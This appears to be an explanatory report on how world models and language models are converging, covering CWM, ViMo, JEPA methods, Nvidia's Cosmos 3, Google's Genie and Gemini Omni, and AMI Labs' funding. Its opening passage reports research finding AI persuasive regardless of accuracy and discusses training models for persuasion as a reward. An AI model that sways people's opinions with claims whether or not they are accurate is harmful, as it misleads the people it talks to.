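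The AI models' advantage came largely from speed. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well across people and AI. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had a better understanding of the listener's mind, which would have been a kind of world model.

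A measured change in opinion could in principle serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, but it would be slow and dangerous. Each measurement takes a conversation of about 14 minutes. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive, so training for persuasion alone would do little to reward accuracy. AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

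### Training on program execution

All these records belong to language models, in most cases working with ordinary software tools. World modelling can still enter such a system through its training data. Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), is a language model with 32 billion parameters that learned partly from recordings of running Python programs. The recordings show the values of a program's variables as each line runs:

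- State: glasses = 3
- Action: run the line "glasses = glasses − 1"
- Next state: glasses = 2

Ordinary code contains only the instructions, and a reader has to work out the program's state before and after each one runs. Meta also trained the model on recordings of agents entering commands in isolated computer environments and receiving the results. It then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming, mathematics and software engineering.

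CWM can simulate a Python program step by step. It also scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when it could make several attempts and select among them. That score doesn't show how much the recordings helped, because CWM also received extensive reinforcement learning. Meta's report presents CWM's general coding scores as independent of its world-modelling ability. Qwen-AgentWorld is better evidence of a benefit, because learning to predict software environments also produced better agents. This result counts against the prediction that language models gain little from world modelling.

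CWM combines a world model and a language model in a narrow sense, because one network both writes code and predicts p(s′ | s, a) for a computer. But both jobs use text tokens, the same transformer and the same next-token objective, so Meta could borrow the task of predicting an action's result without combining two technologies. CWM's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a network that predicts video will also learn to write good code.

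Running a line of Python gives the exact next state, usually in far less time than a large model needs to predict it. A learned simulator is more useful when running the program is slow, expensive or risky, or when the agent doesn't have all the files.

### Predicting the next screen

A computer-use agent operating a phone can't always undo a payment or a sent message, so it may help to predict the next screen before tapping a button.

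*ViMo* (2025) describes a model that predicts the screen as an image. Image generators often distort small lettering, and a single wrong character can change a price or a name. ViMo therefore divides the work:

1. It replaces the text on the current screen with blank placeholders.
2. An image generator predicts the layout and graphics after a proposed action.
3. A language model predicts the words that belong in the new placeholders.
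4. The system combines the two, and the agent compares the predicted screens for different actions.

The forecasts helped agents choose better actions. This is composition, in which each kind of model does the part that suits it. Here the language model also predicts the environment.

The world model in *MobileDreamer* (2026) represents a screen as a "textual sketch" instead of an image. The sketch keeps the elements relevant to the task and their positions, and the model predicts the sketch that will follow each possible action. A screen has no natural reading order, so the training method does not penalise the model for listing the right elements in a different order. Looking ahead with this model improved success on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, by 5.25%, or about six tasks if that figure is in percentage points.

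The gain is small but supports adding a world model to an agent, though not specifically a video model, since the predictions are text. A phone screen is much easier to describe in words than a crumpled shirt, because its designers built it from labelled parts. ViMo argues for images on the grounds that descriptions lose visual detail. That loss matters more for an agent that edits photographs than for one that sets an alarm.

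### JEPA methods applied to language

The reverse possibility is that methods from world models could take over language tasks. LeCun has co-authored two attempts, both based on JEPA.

*VL-JEPA* (2025) answers questions about images and video. It predicts a single latent for the meaning of the whole answer, rather than writing the answer one token at a time, and a small decoder turns the latent into words only when text is needed. With the same image encoder and training data, and half as many trainable parameters, it outperformed a model trained to predict tokens. It can also process a video continuously and produce text only when the meaning changes, which reduced decoding operations by a factor of 2.85 with similar performance.

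The tests involved classifying videos, finding a video that matches a description, and answering short questions. For these tasks, it helps that "the glass fell" and "the glass dropped to the floor" can have nearly the same latent representation. The same compression would be risky in programming, where replacing "<" with "<=" can make a loop run one time too many. Literary writers also spend much of their effort choosing between phrases that have the same meaning.

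*LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) keeps the exact words by adding a JEPA objective to a language model's usual one. It uses pairs of texts that express the same thing, such as a request in English and the code that carries it out:

loss = next-token loss + λ × d(Pred(Enc(request)), Enc(code))

Enc is the language model's latent for a text, Pred is its prediction of the other text's latent, d is the distance between the two latents, and λ is the weight of the new term. In several families of small language models, this method beat ordinary training on tasks that included writing search patterns, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems.

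The improvement is evidence that latent prediction can help with code. But the method still needs the next-token loss, because the latent term alone would not teach the model to write anything. It also needs matching pairs, which are common for code and its descriptions but rare for novels. Neither system takes an action as input or predicts its effect, so while they show that a JEPA objective can be useful for language, they don't show that a world model can replace a language model.

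No world model without a language component has yet competed with language models at writing software or prose. Language models therefore lead partly because the most direct comparison has not been made. To compete, such a world model would have to write exact text as well as predict states, and it would probably have to learn from the same documents and code that language models use.

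## What laboratories have built and funded

Several companies now offer models that handle text, video and actions under one name, which may be another sign of convergence. The release of a system is good evidence that its design works well enough to use, but readers need a technical report to learn which parts share weights and whether one kind of training helped another. The most detailed report covers Cosmos 3, which Nvidia released in June 2026 and presents as a single model for robots, vehicles and industrial cameras.

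### What Cosmos 3 takes in and produces

Cosmos 3 handles text, images, video, sound and actions. Its job depends on which of these the user supplies and which it has to generate:

- From a picture of a glass near the edge of a table and a movement of a robot's gripper, it generates the video that follows. This is p(s′ | s, a), so Cosmos 3 meets the functional definition of a world model.
- From a video of the push, it infers the gripper's movement.
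- From the picture and an instruction, it generates both the movement and the video, as a WAM does.
- From the picture and a question, it writes an answer, as a multimodal language model does.

Nvidia wrote all movements in a common format so that cars, cameras, robot arms and human hands could share training. If Tₜ is the position and orientation of a gripper or camera at time t, the action is the change since the previous moment:

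ΔTₜ = Tₜ₋₁⁻¹ Tₜ

A move of ten centimetres to the gripper's right then has the same description wherever the gripper starts. The training set contains 61,300 hours of recorded actions. Two-thirds of those hours come from people wearing head cameras, and less than a tenth come from robots.

### Two towers joined in one direction

Each layer of Cosmos 3 has two complete sets of weights. One set, the "reasoner", processes text and the images the model has to understand. The other, the "generator", processes the video, sound and actions it has to produce. The two use different encoders, so the model encodes an image differently depending on whether the user asks a question about it or wants it animated.

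The two towers meet only in the attention layers. In attention, each token has a query Q, which determines what it looks for, and a key K and value V, which determine what it offers to other tokens. With R for the reasoner and G for the generator, *Cosmos 3* gives these rules:

- Reasoner output = attention(Q_R, K_R, V_R)
- Generator output = attention(Q_G, [K_R, K_G], [V_R, V_G])

The generator reads from both towers, but the reasoner reads only from itself. So if the generator produces a video of the glass falling, the reasoner can use it to answer a question only if someone feeds the finished video back in. The generator doesn't run when the task is only to write text.

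The training order separates the towers further:

1. Nvidia started from Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's multimodal language model. It trained this model on 22 million examples, mostly images with text, and then on 2.2 million more that concentrated on robots, driving and fixed cameras. The result was the reasoner.
2. It copied the reasoner's weights to give the generator a starting point.
3. It trained the generator on 767 million images and 348 million video clips, keeping the reasoner frozen.
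4. It continued training the generator on a smaller, better-selected mixture, a quarter of which was recordings with actions.
5. It fine-tuned separate copies for particular jobs.

The third stage supplied more than 90% of the generator's training tokens. Nvidia froze the reasoner during this stage to preserve its understanding of language and images, so the reasoner did not learn from the video used in it.

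Cosmos 3 is therefore a borderline case. It counts as one network under the rule Kadam and Parsa applied to π₀, because the generator reads from the language side at every layer. But merger in the strong sense also requires joint training, and most of the video training changed only half of the network. The design is closer to a language model with a video generator attached than to the networks Tong and colleagues trained from scratch.

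Language seems to help the generator. In a smaller experiment, Nvidia trained one generator alongside the original Qwen3-VL and another alongside its own reasoner. With Nvidia's reasoner, the accuracy score for videos generated from text rose from 73.7 to 75.7, and the score for robot scenes rose from 66.5 to 71.3. For videos that started from an image, the overall gain was only 0.8 points, and the scores for driving and common sense fell slightly. Both generators used a language model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse a generator would be without one.

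The larger version, Super, has 64 billion parameters, four times as many as Nano. Tong and colleagues' measurements imply that a dense network four times larger should train on about 11 times as much visual data. Nvidia instead gave Super 42% fewer tokens than Nano in the main video stage. This may be one reason Super is barely better on some video tests, scoring 80.0 against Nano's 79.4 on videos generated from text. That test may also be too easy to show a difference between them, since Super leads by more on Physics-IQ, 43.8 to 40.2.

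### Scores against specialised models

The table compares Cosmos 3 with the best rival that Nvidia tested on each task.

| Task | Cosmos 3 | Best rival tested | Version of Cosmos 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images and video | 73.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.5 | Super |
| Questions about robotics | 57.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.2 | Super |
| Video from text | 80.0 | Veo 3.1, 79.1 | Super |
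| Physics-IQ, from one image | 43.8 | Sora 2, 42.3 | Super |
| Images from text | 91.4 | Gemini 3 Pro Image, 90.7 | Super, fine-tuned for images |
| Robot video from actions | 26.0 dB | Ctrl-World, 23.0 dB | Super, fine-tuned on robot data |
| Simulated robot tasks, specific instructions | 39.7% | π0.5, 28.1% | Nano, fine-tuned as a policy |

Cosmos 3 impressively comes close to specialist models or beats them on all these tasks, but its scores come from four different sets of weights, as the last column shows. Without its extra training, for example, Super scored 87.3 on images, slightly below the open image generator FLUX.2. Cosmos 3 is as much a shared starting point for several specialised models as it is one general model.

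The reasoner's general score is only 0.9 points above that of Qwen3-VL, the model it started from. It gained more on physical questions, such as judging whether a generated video obeys physical laws, where it scored 47.4 compared with Qwen3-VL's 36.8 and Gemini's 28.7. However, Nvidia trained it on questions from the video collection that the benchmark is named after. On MMMU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning with images, it scored 48.1 and Gemini 76.7. Its large lead on driving questions is hard to interpret because Nvidia built two of the three tests, and one of those two has only 50 videos.

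Nvidia had Claude Opus 4.6, another company's language model, rewrite the video benchmark prompts in the structured format that Cosmos 3 had seen in training. The reasoner can do this too, but the published video generation scores partly measure Cosmos 3 and Claude together. Claude's help could matter because Cosmos 3 leads Veo 3.1 by only 0.9 points and Sora 2 by 1.5.

The robot results are stronger, and most of the advantage comes from the training stage that introduced actions. Nvidia repeated the fine-tuning on versions of Cosmos 3 that had skipped this stage. Super's score for predicting robot video fell from 26.0 to 22.7 decibels, slightly below Ctrl-World's. Nano's success rate on robot tasks fell from 39.7% to 30.2%, two points above π0.5's. Ordinary video alone had therefore produced models about as good as the specialists. The extra stage also included better-selected video, so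 actions may not account for the whole gain.

As in OneWM, learning to predict and learning to act helped each other. Nvidia tested this in a simulation where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. A small version of Cosmos 3 trained to predict video, infer actions and choose actions covered 77.3% of the target, while a version trained only to choose actions covered 74.1%.

Cosmos 3 also ranked first on RoboArena, where people compare policies on real robots without knowing which is which. At the end of May it led by 85 points after 20 comparisons, with a standard deviation of 122, so the lead could easily have been due to chance.

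The Cosmos 3 family has since become more specialised. In November, Nvidia added four models for interactive simulation, announced in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026). *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of them. In Sim-Transfer, a conventional physics engine calculates the contacts and distances, and the network only turns the result into realistic camera images. Sim-Bimanual predicts the images directly from a two-armed robot's 59 joint values. O'Shei considers the physics engine far more reliable for testing robots, because small errors in a learned model's predictions accumulate until a firm grip turns into visual noise. His short blog post includes no measurements, but Nvidia released both kinds of model, which suggests that it doesn't expect one merged model to suit every job.

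### From single networks to separate products

Other systems range from apparently single networks that combine world models and language models to products that barely overlap with language models. The model in *Emu3.5* (2025), which generates text and images by predicting what comes next in a sequence, is near the combined end. Google has products at several points in this range, while the work of World Labs and AMI Labs overlaps little with language models.

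| System | How language and world modelling fit together | Main public evidence | Several networks under one name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3.5 | One predictor for text and images | Technical paper | Presented as one |
| Cosmos 3 | Two towers joined by attention | Technical report and downloadable weights | Yes, several fine-tuned versions |
| Gemini Omni | Language model and video generation combined in some way | Announcements | Unclear from Google's descriptions |
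| Genie 4 | World model steered by Gemini | Announcements | Yes, at least for steering |
| World Labs' Marble | Text prompts for a 3D scene generator | Product and essays | Unclear from the company's descriptions |
| AMI Labs' JEPA programme | World model, possibly alongside a VLA | Research papers, no product | Not applicable |

*Emu3.5* calls its network a world model and reports that the network can explore generated scenes and manipulate objects in them. It also reports that this was the first model of its type to match proprietary diffusion models in both speed and image quality. This matters for merging world models with language models because predicting an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, is usually slow. A diffusion model can refine the whole image at once, which is why Nvidia and many others combine diffusion with piece-by-piece prediction. These claims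 mostly concern images, so they are weaker evidence about whether the same network could compete with a good language model at writing or programming.

Gemini Omni, introduced in May 2026, is Google's clearest move towards merging world models and language models. According to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash*, the first version accepts text, images, audio and video but generates only video, with other outputs "coming in time". Users can edit a video by conversation, and each instruction builds on the last. *Omni experts share what excites them most about the model* (Lanquist, 2026) describes the broader aim as creating anything from any input.

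Google says that Omni combines "Gemini's core intelligence" with media generation, and that it will replace Veo in the Gemini app. That could equally well describe a single jointly trained network or a language model that directs a separate video generator. Veo 3 already worked partly in the second way, since it used a language model to rewrite prompts. Omni also doesn't fit the functional definition of a world model well, because it returns a finished clip of up to ten seconds, whereas an agent needs to take an action, see the result and choose again.

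Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced in October that Genie 4 simulates interactive worlds in real time, with sound and with "steering powered by Gemini models". This is composition, with a language model directing a world model. Google DeepMind's website lists Genie 4 and Veo as "specialized models", separate from Gemini and Gemini Omni. So although Google is bringing video generation into the Gemini brand, it still develops its interactive world model as a separate product line. Waymo's simulator builds on Genie 3, an earlier model in that line.

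*National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) describes a test in which Google DeepMind placed SIMA 2, an agent trained on commercial video games, in worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent had never seen these worlds but could find its way around, follow instructions and complete tasks. This is promising for training agents, though the caution from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* experiment still applies.

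Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan have had access to Genie 4 since 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). People outside Google can therefore see how it responds to their actions, but judging how accurately it simulates physics would still require tests with known outcomes, such as pushing the same simulated glass by two centimetres and by ten.

World Labs separates the two technologies more sharply. Its founder, Fei-Fei Li, wrote in June that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the statistical structure of space and time, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Marble reflects this division: it uses language mainly to specify a scene, then outputs geometry. This is evidence that a world model can be useful without being able to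 write an essay, but it doesn't show that a merged model would do the same job worse.

AMI Labs has chosen applications outside the usual two categories of robots and code. Tran reports that the company hopes to sell to manufacturers, car companies and aerospace firms, and that LeCun wants to model jet engines, steel mills and chemical plants with thousands of sensors. The sensors produce streams of numbers for which there may be little useful text or video on the internet. A JEPA could suit this data because it can learn from any kind of data and ignore unpredictable noise. In early tests, JEPAs matched generative models using between one-sixth and two-thirds as much training data, but it is unclear whether that advantage lasts at larger scales.

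AMI's first partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes notes on medical consultations. Nabla hopes for systems that predict how a patient's condition will develop, and argues that a world model's explicit internal state would be easier for regulators to audit than a language model's text. That advantage isn't guaranteed, because a latent state is a list of unlabelled numbers, and reading even an 8×8 board from one took carefully designed probes in the Othello studies.

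The best evidence for AMI's approach is V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's former employer, Meta, developed before AMI was founded in December 2025. After its video training, V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot data to plan movements with unfamiliar objects. AMI does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years.

### Funding and the use of "world model" in marketing

AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of about $3.5 billion in March 2026, in what was reportedly the largest seed round for a European startup. The size of the round is evidence that investors expect world models to become valuable. It is much weaker evidence about which design will work, because AMI had published no product results and investors may have invested because of LeCun's reputation.

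Nvidia invested in AMI, whose founder argues against generating pixels, and three months later released Cosmos 3, which generates them. Nvidia sells the chips that both approaches use, so it can profit from world models without knowing whether JEPA, video generation or a merged network will prevail.

Investors can also prefer generative world models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Tran notes that these models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, and that engineers can reuse methods developed for language models. Both advantages make an investment less risky, even if the resulting model still simulates collisions incorrectly.

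Investors are betting far more on language models than on world models, though the size of their bets does not measure technical merit. ABC News reports that they are committing trillions of dollars to leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, at least a thousand times AMI's seed round. The same article describes Louis Castricato, who left his research on language models at Brown University after concluding that little fundamental work remained. He is now betting on world models with Overworld, his startup that generates video-game worlds.

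Product names are no more reliable. LeCun has called "world model" a buzzword, and companies have good reason to use it generously. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of world models when he presented Gemini Omni, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026), although its first version was a tool for making and editing videos. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 open world foundation model for physical AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the launch that Cosmos 3 would cut the time needed to train and evaluate robots and similar systems from months to days. That saving would not show whether learning language had improved the network's handling of video, or the reverse.

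A leading coding model that owed part of its skill to predicting video would be much better evidence of merger. Cosmos 3 does not provide that evidence, because none of the 48 benchmarks for its reasoner tests programming. Its smallest version, Edge, comes closest, because Nvidia trained its language model from scratch on data that included code. That model scored 76.3% on problems from a university-run mathematics competition, compared with 22.9% for a Qwen model of the same size. But Nvidia reports this score for the text-only stage of training, before the model had learned from any images or video.
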